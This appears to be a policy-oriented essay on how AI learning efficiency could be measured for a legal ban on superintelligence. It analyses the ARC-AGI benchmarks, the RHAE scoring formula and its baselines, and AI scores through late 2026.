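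If Sutskever is right, a performance test on the day of release could miss a superintelligence. The later wording of the Sanders–Casar bill describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, and Sutskever's 15-year-old would not yet exceed a competent professional in any of them. The bill's provisions on precursors might still cover such a system, but the main definition would apply only after the system had spent some time at work.

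### Four quantities

When people call a system a fast or powerful learner, they may mean that it needs few examples, that it uses little time or computing, that it eventually becomes very skilled, or that it can learn many kinds of task. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *On the Definition of Intelligence* describes pigeons that learned to classify images of breast tissue with up to 95 per cent accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training. A group of four pigeons did about as well as specialist pathologists. The birds became highly skilled within weeks, but they could presumably learn only a small range of medical work.

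Suppose two AI systems learn to process insurance claims. The figures are invented.

| | System C | System D | Better learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to reach 90% accuracy | 40 | 4,000 | C |
| Computing time needed to reach 90% accuracy | 30 hours | 1 hour | D |
| Highest accuracy it ever reaches | 93% | 98% | D |
| Kinds of office task it can learn, out of 20 | 15 | 6 | C |

A threshold based on examples would catch C first, and one based on computing time would catch D first. How the two compare also depends on how many claims the insurer has. If it has millions of old claims on file, D's need for more examples hardly matters. If it has just started selling a new kind of policy and has received only 50 claims, only C can reach 90 per cent accuracy.

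Chollet's formula counts the information in the examples, requires a level of skill and averages over a chosen set of tasks, but leaves out computing time. Legg and Hutter's score rises with performance across a very wide range of environments, and depends on speed only through how each environment gives rewards. SAI uses time as its metric but also requires superhuman final skill and enormous breadth. Sutskever's student would learn broadly and, presumably, quickly.

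*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) explicitly separates two of the quantities in a thermodynamic account. "Adaptive reach" is the breadth of environments in which a system can use what it has learned, and "acquisition efficiency" is how little energy it spends on learning. Energy is a possible substitute for computing time, and a meter can measure it. But the paper acknowledges that it still lacks a good way to distinguish useful structure inside a system from merely abundant structure.

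How broadly a system can learn depends heavily on how much time, memory and data it is allowed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has disputed LeCun's view that humans are specialised, arguing that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time, memory and attention, people manage only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, so a statutory test of whether a system "can learn any office job" is incomplete until the drafter adds limits on data and computing, such as 100 examples and a day of computing.

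### Three ways to learn after release

A system can learn in three ways after its developer has finished building it, and these differ in what lasts and in who does the work.

Learning within a session means improving at a task while working on it. For example, a language model does better after a user shows it a few examples, or an agent does better after exploring an unfamiliar program and taking notes. Only saved notes outlast the session. Current systems routinely learn this way, and the ARC-AGI tests mostly measure this kind of learning. Sutskever said in 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", but he was speaking generally about the models of the time, and the newer ARC-AGI results are better evidence about systems in late 2026.

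Retraining and fine-tuning change the weights. In fine-tuning, a developer or customer continues training the model on a smaller set of examples, such as an insurer's old claims, and the modified model keeps the new skill. This is also routine, but people do much of the work. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, notes that someone has to choose the settings of a fine-tuning run, including how strongly each example changes the model. He makes the same point about prompts and about retrieval, in which a model looks things up in outside documents. If a fine-tuned model handles claims well, its engineers deserve some of the credit, so an examiner would have to decide whether to measure the learning efficiency of the model alone or of the model and its team together.

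Continual learning would combine the advantages of both. The system would keep learning from its own work and retain what it learned, as a junior employee does, without a separate training project. Continual learning still seems to be largely a research aim. Chen noted in January 2026 that most AI agents learn only during training, whereas people learn by interacting with their surroundings. In May, Kriuk listed prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval as the main ways large models adapt. Saved notes provide part of the benefit, but only when the agent finds the right ones and applies them correctly.

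Sutskever's picture requires continual learning, since his 15-year-old has to become a doctor and remain one. Patel added that many copies of one model, unlike people, could learn different jobs at the same time and then merge what they had learned. If a thousand copies each worked for a week, the merged model would have about 19 years of working experience. Patel suggested that such a model might in effect become superintelligent even if it never improved its own software.

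Merging what many copies of a model have learned wouldn't necessarily raise learning efficiency as Chollet defines it, because all the relevant information the copies received would count as experience. But the model would learn faster in calendar time than any person could, and a threshold that counted only examples wouldn't account for that speed.

### Can broad training imitate learning?

Every attempt to measure learning from outside faces the objection that a developer can train a system on so many kinds of task that it rarely meets a new one. When an examiner shows it three examples of an apparently unfamiliar puzzle, it recognises which stored method fits and applies it, which looks like very fast learning. Three examples can easily contain enough information to pick one method out of a million, since that takes only about 20 yes-or-no answers (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million).

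One answer is that people also rely on prior knowledge when they learn quickly. Sutskever credits LeCun with the observation that teenagers learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. But they start with eyesight and a sense of movement that evolved over a very long time, so ten hours is a poor measure of how much they needed to know. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and locomotion. He doubts that it works for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and concludes that people probably also have a better way of learning. If so, knowing a lot is different from being able to learn, and a test should be able to distinguish the two.

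The best way to tell whether a system is learning or relying on a stored method is to change the task. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone altered the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. An examiner could test a modern system the same way by altering a rule in a task it already does well and recording its skill over the next twenty attempts. Either kind of system will do worse at first, but only the one that learns will recover.

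To make a task new in the relevant sense, an examiner has to change how its parts work together, so that the system must work out something the examples don't state directly. Adding random detail is not enough. For example, if the examiner randomly assigns one of eight actions to each of 200 symbols, the resulting code contains 600 bits of information, so no system will already have it stored, but learning it requires only memory.

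A developer could respond by training on millions of altered tasks. The system might eventually recover from every alteration examiners could devise, and a sceptic could still say it was only imitating a learner. That distinction matters to a theory of intelligence, but a legislator can ignore it, because a system that picks up each new job as quickly as a person does has the ability the law is meant to limit, regardless of how it was trained.

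Partial imitation is harder to deal with. A system might recover quickly from the kinds of alteration its developer had prepared it for and slowly from all others. The examiner would then overestimate how well it learns, unless the test included alterations the developer had not anticipated.

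## How the ARC-AGI tests turn learning efficiency into a score

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-developed attempt to measure learning on tasks the learner has never seen. Chollet released the first with his 2019 paper, and ARC Prize, the non-profit he co-founded in 2024, has added two more. The first two tests check whether a system can work out a rule from a few examples. Only the third measures how much practice the system uses, so it comes closest to what a law based on learning efficiency would need.

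### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to find the rule that turns every input into its output and apply it to a new input. In a simple case, each input might contain several shapes and each output only the largest. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer chains of reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the newest test, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

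The score on both tests is the percentage of puzzles a system solves. Every solver gets the same examples, so in Chollet's terms the tests hold experience roughly constant. A system that could find a puzzle's rule from one example scores no higher than one that needs all of them.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games, called "environments". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

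Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The instructions for AI systems begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise only explain how to submit a move. The player has to try things, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20, in which the player moves around a map and has to put a symbol through several transformations before taking it to a matching object.

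Each game has at least six levels, and the player must finish one to reach the next. The first is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier, so passing an early level by luck doesn't help much later. The games use only Core Knowledge and avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go".

ARC Prize also checked whether the games were too easy to win by guessing or too similar to each other. Its target was for random moves to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although tutorial levels can be easier (random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries). The designers judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This similarity test is a rough but usable version of the relative complexity in Chollet's formula.

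Anyone can play 25 of the games. Of the 110 private games, ARC Prize uses 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the other 55 for its prize competition. The paper describes the public games as much easier than the private ones for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one. Outsiders can't check which description is right, because ARC Prize has published detailed human results only for the public games.

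### From moves to a percentage

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. An action is any command that affects the game. An examiner calculates RHAE as follows:

1. For each level, rank the human players who completed it by how few actions they used, and take the upper median. With four or five players, that is the third. Their number of actions is the human baseline, h.
2. Divide h by the number of actions the AI used, a, and square the result.
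3. Cap the level's score at 115 per cent. A level the AI did not complete scores zero.
4. Average the level scores within each game, weighting each by its level number, so that level 5 counts five times as much as level 1.
5. Cap the game's score at the weighted share of levels the AI completed.
6. Average the scores of all the games.

In symbols:

Level score = min[ 1.15, (h ÷ a)² ]

Game score = min[ weights of completed levels ÷ all weights, sum of (level number × level score) ÷ all weights ]

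ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. Without the square, an AI that used twice as many moves as a person would still get half marks. The level cap stops one shortcut from dominating the game's score. If people need 20 moves and an AI finds a trick that takes two, the uncapped ratio of 10 would outweigh its results on the other levels.

Suppose a game has five levels, and an AI completes the first four.

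| Level (weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| Total (15) | | | | 5.5 |

The AI scores 5.5 ÷ 15, or 36.7 per cent, although it completed 80 per cent of the levels. It lost 33.3 points by missing the last level and another 30 by taking twice as many actions as people on levels 2 and 4. On the four levels it completed, it used 130 actions against 80 for the human baseline, about 1.6 times as many. A court would therefore be wrong to read 36.7 per cent as "about a third as good as a person". Real runs show a similar gap between levels completed and score. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, or 78 per cent, scored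 59.4 per cent.

ARC Prize's paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its formula caps the ratio h ÷ a at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of up to 132 per cent, while its prose gives the maximum as 115 per cent. The prose is probably right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also limits a level's score to 1.15, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* records a rise in the level-score cap "from 100% to 115%", and *Schema* (2026), by independent researchers, applies the cap after squaring.

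The order of capping and squaring can change a result considerably. Suppose an AI plays levels 1 to 4 in half the human number of moves, and level 5 in one and a half times as many. If the cap comes after squaring, the AI scores 91.5 per cent. If the cap comes first, the AI scores 100 per cent, because its extra credit on the early levels makes up for its extra moves on the last. With a legal threshold of 95 per cent, the same system would be legal under one version of the formula and illegal under the other.

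To save money, ARC Prize also ends a run when the AI has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes that many actions earns only 4 per cent anyway. But the AI also loses the chance to play every later level. Suppose it matches people on level 1, needs six times the baseline to understand level 2, and matches people from then on. It would score 87 per cent without the limit and 6.7 per cent with it. Systems that start slowly and then improve may be rare, but a legal test with this limit would miss their ability to learn.

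### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize often reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that, for every game, at least two of about ten testers finished all the levels. A typical person may still be unable to finish most of the games.

The testers were members of the public with no special training. They came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize paid them a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and cut off at 30. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the designers revised or dropped the games that too few people could finish.

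Requiring two solvers is a fairly low bar. If only one person in ten could solve a game, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance that two or more of ten randomly chosen testers would solve it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, where testers finished all the levels in 145 of 342 plays, or 42 per cent. Only six of the games were finished by more than half of their players. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

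These figures probably understate what people could do if they kept trying. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so many players seem to have given up long before the time limit. Because players earned $5 for each game they solved, it made sense to abandon a hard game and hope for an easier one. ARC Prize discarded the sessions of players who took this to extremes.

ARC-AGI-2 has a similar problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses a case in which only two to five of nine people found the intended solution.

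The efficiency baseline is also more demanding than a median of all players would be, because it counts only first-time players who completed the level, according to *VISTA* (2026). As players get stuck and drop out of the calculation, the baselines for later levels, which carry the most weight, come from the most successful players. On the last level of bp35, only two of 14 players finished, and the slower of the two set the baseline.

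In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls all this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its metric to guarantee high human scores and low AI scores. The accusation is too strong, since ARC Prize published its rules and released the recordings that let others check them. By momom2's rough estimate, made by reading the paper's graphs with an AI's help, the average person would score between 40 and 80 per cent. This is plausible, since a person who matched the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and then gave up would score 66.7 per cent.

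Legislators would have to decide which people to use as the benchmark. A ban on systems that learn "as efficiently as people" would apply much earlier if the benchmark were the average tester rather than the median finisher. ARC Prize has good reason to leave out the people who gave up, because it wants to measure how efficiently people learn when they do learn. A legislator concerned about machines that can replace or outwit ordinary people might prefer to count everyone.

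### The baseline changed in April 2026

At launch, the test's baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is much stricter than the median player, and level scores were capped at 100 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115 per cent on 14 April, less than a month later, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

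ARC Prize gave two reasons. First, in at least one level, a player could make an early choice without enough information and then be unable to finish in the fewest possible moves, so a baseline set by one of the best runs partly rewarded luck. Second, with a cap of 100 per cent, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100 per cent overall. The higher cap lets strong results on other levels make up for a poor one.

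Both reasons are sensible, and ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point. But AI systems were scoring below 1 per cent at the time, so almost any change to the baseline would have looked small. The effect could be large for systems near the human level. Suppose ten people complete a level in 20, 24, 27, 30, 33, 36, 40, 45, 52 and 60 moves. The old baseline is the second-best player's 24 moves, and the new one is the upper median, 36. An AI that takes 36 moves would have scored 44 per cent on that level in March, and scores 100 per cent now.

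The published scores don't isolate the effect of the more lenient baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25 per cent in The Decoder's launch report to 0.50 per cent in the revised paper, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20 per cent. A more lenient baseline can't lower the score for the same moves, so something else must have changed too, possibly the runs or the games.

A law banning every system that scored above 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have become stricter on 14 April without a vote in any legislature. A statute that relied on RHAE would have to specify which version of the formula and its baselines applies, or who may change them.

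### What a count of moves leaves out

ARC Prize does not count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, so an AI can do any amount of work between moves without affecting its score. *Schema* describes an agent that writes a program to simulate the game and then searches the simulation for a solution. In one example, the agent examined 795 distinct simulated positions to find a plan of 15 moves, and only those 15 moves would count. People also think ahead, but they do not examine hundreds of positions in a few seconds.

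RHAE doesn't count computing power or money either, though ARC Prize plots the cost of each run beside the score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, running the model on the 55 semi-private games cost roughly $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings, or about $300 to $900 a game. Human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses. The score also doesn't count pretraining, and ARC Prize sets no limit on the computing used to pretrain the models in outside submissions.

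ARC Prize defends counting only moves on the grounds that people and machines have no common unit of thought. A move is the same for both, and a system that guesses blindly uses a lot of them. In the real world, moves also often cost money or cause harm. A robot that breaks ten machines while learning to repair them is a poor learner, however little electricity it used. The paper also claims that action efficiency combines data, time, computing and risk in one number. This is hard to accept for computing, because a system can save moves by computing more.

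The count also combines learning the rules with applying them. Suppose a level takes at least 30 moves for somebody who already knows the rules. The baseline player takes 50, so about 20 went on learning how the game works. An AI that needs only ten exploratory moves takes 40. It explored half as much as the person, but its total is only 20 per cent lower. On a level with a long route and simple rules, RHAE mostly measures planning. ARC Prize has estimates of the fewest moves each level needs, so it could in principle subtract them, but the small differences that remained would depend heavily on luck.

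### Comparison with Chollet's formula

Chollet's definition inspired the test, but RHAE is a different calculation.

| Term in Chollet's formula | What ARC-AGI-3 uses |
|---|---|
| Scope of tasks | 135 hand-made games, 55 of them for scoring commercial models |
| Task value | Equal for every game, with more weight on later levels |
| Skill threshold | Completing the level |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | No measurement; designers make the private games unlike the public ones |
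| Priors (P) | No measurement; designers try to make only Core Knowledge useful |
| Experience (E) | The number of actions |
| Average over curricula | One run, in which the player's own moves determine what it sees |

RHAE measures experience in moves instead of bits. This makes the score computable, unlike Chollet's, but a move that reveals a new rule counts the same as a move into a wall. The opening picture doesn't count as experience, though it can hold up to 16,384 bits (4,096 cells at four bits each). A player that works out more from that picture needs fewer moves, so it gets a higher score, as if it had received less information.

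RHAE has no term for prior knowledge. Chollet's formula ranks system B from the earlier toy case far below system A, but B would probably need fewer exploratory moves and so score higher on RHAE. Training a model on thousands of similar games would raise its score in the same way, and ARC Prize relies on secrecy and novelty, rather than on the scoring formula, to prevent this.

The human testers played about nine games per session, so by the last one they knew that there would be levels, that the first level would be easy and that pressing keys was a good way to begin. An AI starts each game without that practice, although it may have learned much the same things in training.

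Luck matters more in RHAE than in Chollet's formula, because ARC Prize uses a single run, while Chollet's formula averages over every possible course of training. The two formulas also penalise slow learning differently. If a system with no relevant priors needs twice as much experience as another, it scores half as much on Chollet's formula. On RHAE, a system that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the marks.

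Unlike Chollet's score, RHAE has a built-in human level, which is also its maximum. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level about as efficiently as the median finisher, or a little better on some levels to make up for worse results on others. This suits a law that forbids human-level learning, but it is much less useful for one that forbids learning well beyond the human level, because a system that needs half as many moves as people and one that needs a tenth as many would both score 100 per cent. A regulator would have to use the raw counts of moves to tell them apart.

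## What AI systems have scored, and what the scores did not show

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of test conditions and 99.9 per cent under another. AI systems had already caught up on the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, probably in part through practice on similar puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-1, 2019 to 2024

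For five years, training bigger models on more text barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, though it improved AI models at most other tasks. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024).

Programs written specially for the puzzles did better. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one worked. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which keeps adjusting a neural network's weights during the test using each puzzle's examples.

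In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, who had been sceptical of large language models, wrote that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had, and that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI.

OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which ARC Prize allowed, so the model had already seen the format. The higher score passed the 85 per cent mark for ARC Prize's grand prize, but no one won it. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that the prize was for an open-source solution that was also cheap to run. Under a law with a threshold of 80 per cent, no one could have told whether o3 was legal unless the law specified how much computing the model could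 use on the test.

### ARC-AGI-2, 2025 to 2026

Scores fell almost to zero when ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025. Claude 3.7 scored 0 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.3 per cent, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's contest, which ran until November, scored 24 per cent at a computing cost of 20 cents a puzzle. The winning team, from NVIDIA, generated extra puzzles to train a fairly small model and then used test-time training.

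The large commercial models improved much faster. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a launch-day interview with ARC Prize's other co-founder, Mike Knoop, links this success on ARC-AGI-2 to the models of November and December 2025, which were also much better at programming. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years before o3's breakthrough, while scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost nothing to 90 per cent in 16 months.

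### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize doesn't take these scores at face value. Its paper on *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could practise for a test whose questions are secret. A model writes and solves new puzzles in the style of the public ones, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. ARC Prize had made the secret puzzles similar to the public ones to keep scores on the two sets comparable, which meant that practice on imitations of the public puzzles also prepared a model for the secret ones. ARC Prize believes this happened with both tests, whether or not the developers intended it.

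ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without naming the test or explaining that the numbers stood for colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the colour code that ARC puzzles use. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC puzzles or descriptions of them.

This is weaker evidence that a model practised on millions of puzzles. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model trained on much of the internet could learn the colour code, in which 3 is green, without anyone meaning to prepare it for the test. The code also doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

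Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) is better evidence that a system can score well without being a general learner. It describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company trained only on ARC data. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, close to o3's score in 2024. However, o3 was tested on private puzzles, and Cognizant was reporting on its own work. The model scored only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

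Case and Danger's program in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored a tenth of that percentage at the test's launch. A ban on every system that scores above 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 would have outlawed Cognizant's model, even though it presumably can't hold a conversation.

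Chollet's formula would count such practice as priors, so the same percentage would indicate less learning. A statute that required "novel" tasks would have to specify whether a puzzle is novel if nobody has seen it before but the system has practised all the methods needed to solve it.

### ARC-AGI-3, March to July 2026

The first models tested on the full ARC-AGI-3 did very badly, and for a few months their successors did little better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this result both scandalously bad and scandalously good in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. He remarked that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year.

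Within weeks Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. It finished five games that no model had finished before, and matched or beat the human level on four of them. ARC Prize attributed the result to better logical reasoning. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and so could have trained it on similar games, though no one has shown that it did. Developers of some earlier models had also seen the format, because ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025.

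Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was much narrower on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and with Fable 5, another Anthropic model. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

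OpenAI thought the test conditions were holding its model back. ARC Prize's official harness, the software that passes moves and screens between the model and the game, threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens, and people need about 50 moves for the sixth level of a game called vc33.

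OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports how two settings affected GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. With both enabled, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI's figure of 38.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, because the first is for the public games and the second is for the semi-private ones. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, so the public games seem to have been easier, at least for that model.

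Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that this could make comparisons between companies less even, but thought that acceptable if testers reported the settings and cost.

OpenAI estimated from recordings of human players that the average tester scored 48 per cent. This is far below the 90 per cent that Alberto claimed people reliably exceed, but within momom2's rough range of 40 to 80 per cent.

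### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize published results for it under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and under it the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, these were preserved reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI had asked for in July.

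ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 semi-private games at six settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
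| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no extra reasoning as with a little. The 17.7-point gap equals almost ten games, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it. With the Provider Adapter, the best score came at "high" instead of "max", but the difference is less than one game and could easily be due to chance.

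More reasoning also tended to cost less, probably because a model that works out a game early needs fewer moves, and each move is a paid request.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning, far above its best result under the Standard harness. The model presumably has little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain may have come from how the adapter handles the game's history.

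*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far if its title means that the harness did the learning. The adapter contains nothing about the games. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and the people in the San Francisco testing centre could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The better objection is that outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning, so an examiner has to trust that it contains only what the model worked out during the game.

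At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's summary compares Astra with the "median tested human", but the baseline covers only people who completed the level. RHAE caps the credit for beating people, so a lead of this size hardly affects the score.

ARC Prize found that models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as people. It had expected that even models able to finish the games would need many more moves than people. If models keep performing as ARC Prize found, a count of completed levels would give a regulator almost as much information as RHAE.

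The recordings suggest that Astra was working out rules during the games. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and which mechanisms to lengthen or shorten, and in what order. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that experiment as a test of the model and its tools together.

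Astra cost more than human testers. Its 99.9 per cent run cost about $342 a game, against $12.78 for each game a tester attempted. Testers finished only 42 per cent of the public games. If they did as well on the semi-private ones, each finished game cost about $35 including the $5 bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize also gave a figure for only the electricity a human brain would use, less than a tenth of a cent per game, but that comparison is less useful because OpenAI's prices have to cover much more than electricity.

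### Human-level efficiency without AGI

ARC Prize says that Astra has surpassed people on ARC-AGI-3's measure of efficiency, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires human-level efficiency at learning any skill a person can learn, not just the games in ARC-AGI-3. Those games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

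ARC Prize had said at the launch that saturating the test would not prove that a system was AGI, and its paper calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target". These statements count against the possible criticism that it changed its standard after the fact. The Astra scores also cover only half of the private games, while the paper's standard for beating the test is an average over all of them.

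The position is consistent, but it makes the tests one-sided. A low score on tasks that ordinary people can learn is good evidence that a system falls short of human-level learning. A high score shows only that that set of tasks no longer reveals a gap, and ARC Prize then starts work on another. To enforce a prohibition, a prosecutor has to prove that a system has crossed the line, and a high score does not prove that.

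OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch of GPT-6 Astra the start of an "AGI era", according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes notes that success at abstract games can't show whether Astra meets that definition. OpenAI's announcement gave no Astra score for GDPval, the company's own test of valuable tasks in 44 occupations.

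### October to December 2026

The next Astra model may have closed the remaining gap. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, the Brazilian report *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026) said the model was the first to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, though users were complaining of faults. Establishing the result would also require ARC Prize's confirmation and the name of the harness.

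Even if the score is right, going from 99.9 per cent to the maximum of 100 is a gain of only about a twentieth of one game. The test is also less secret than it was. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the company's servers, and it acknowledges in its paper a small risk that the data will leak.

In September ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Case and Danger already refer to an ARC-AGI-4 on open-ended innovation. Those abilities may be closer to what supporters of a ban worry about, but they will be harder to score than a game with a final level.

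### A law written in March 2026

Suppose Congress had passed a law on 25 March 2026, the date of ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), banning the development or deployment of any system that scores 80 per cent or more on the test. Every model then scored below 1 per cent, so the threshold would have seemed far off, and lawmakers could have expected from the history of ARC-AGI-1 that reaching it might take years. In late July the best official score was 30.2 per cent, so the regulator would have had nothing to enforce. About six weeks later it would have had to decide whether Astra was illegal.

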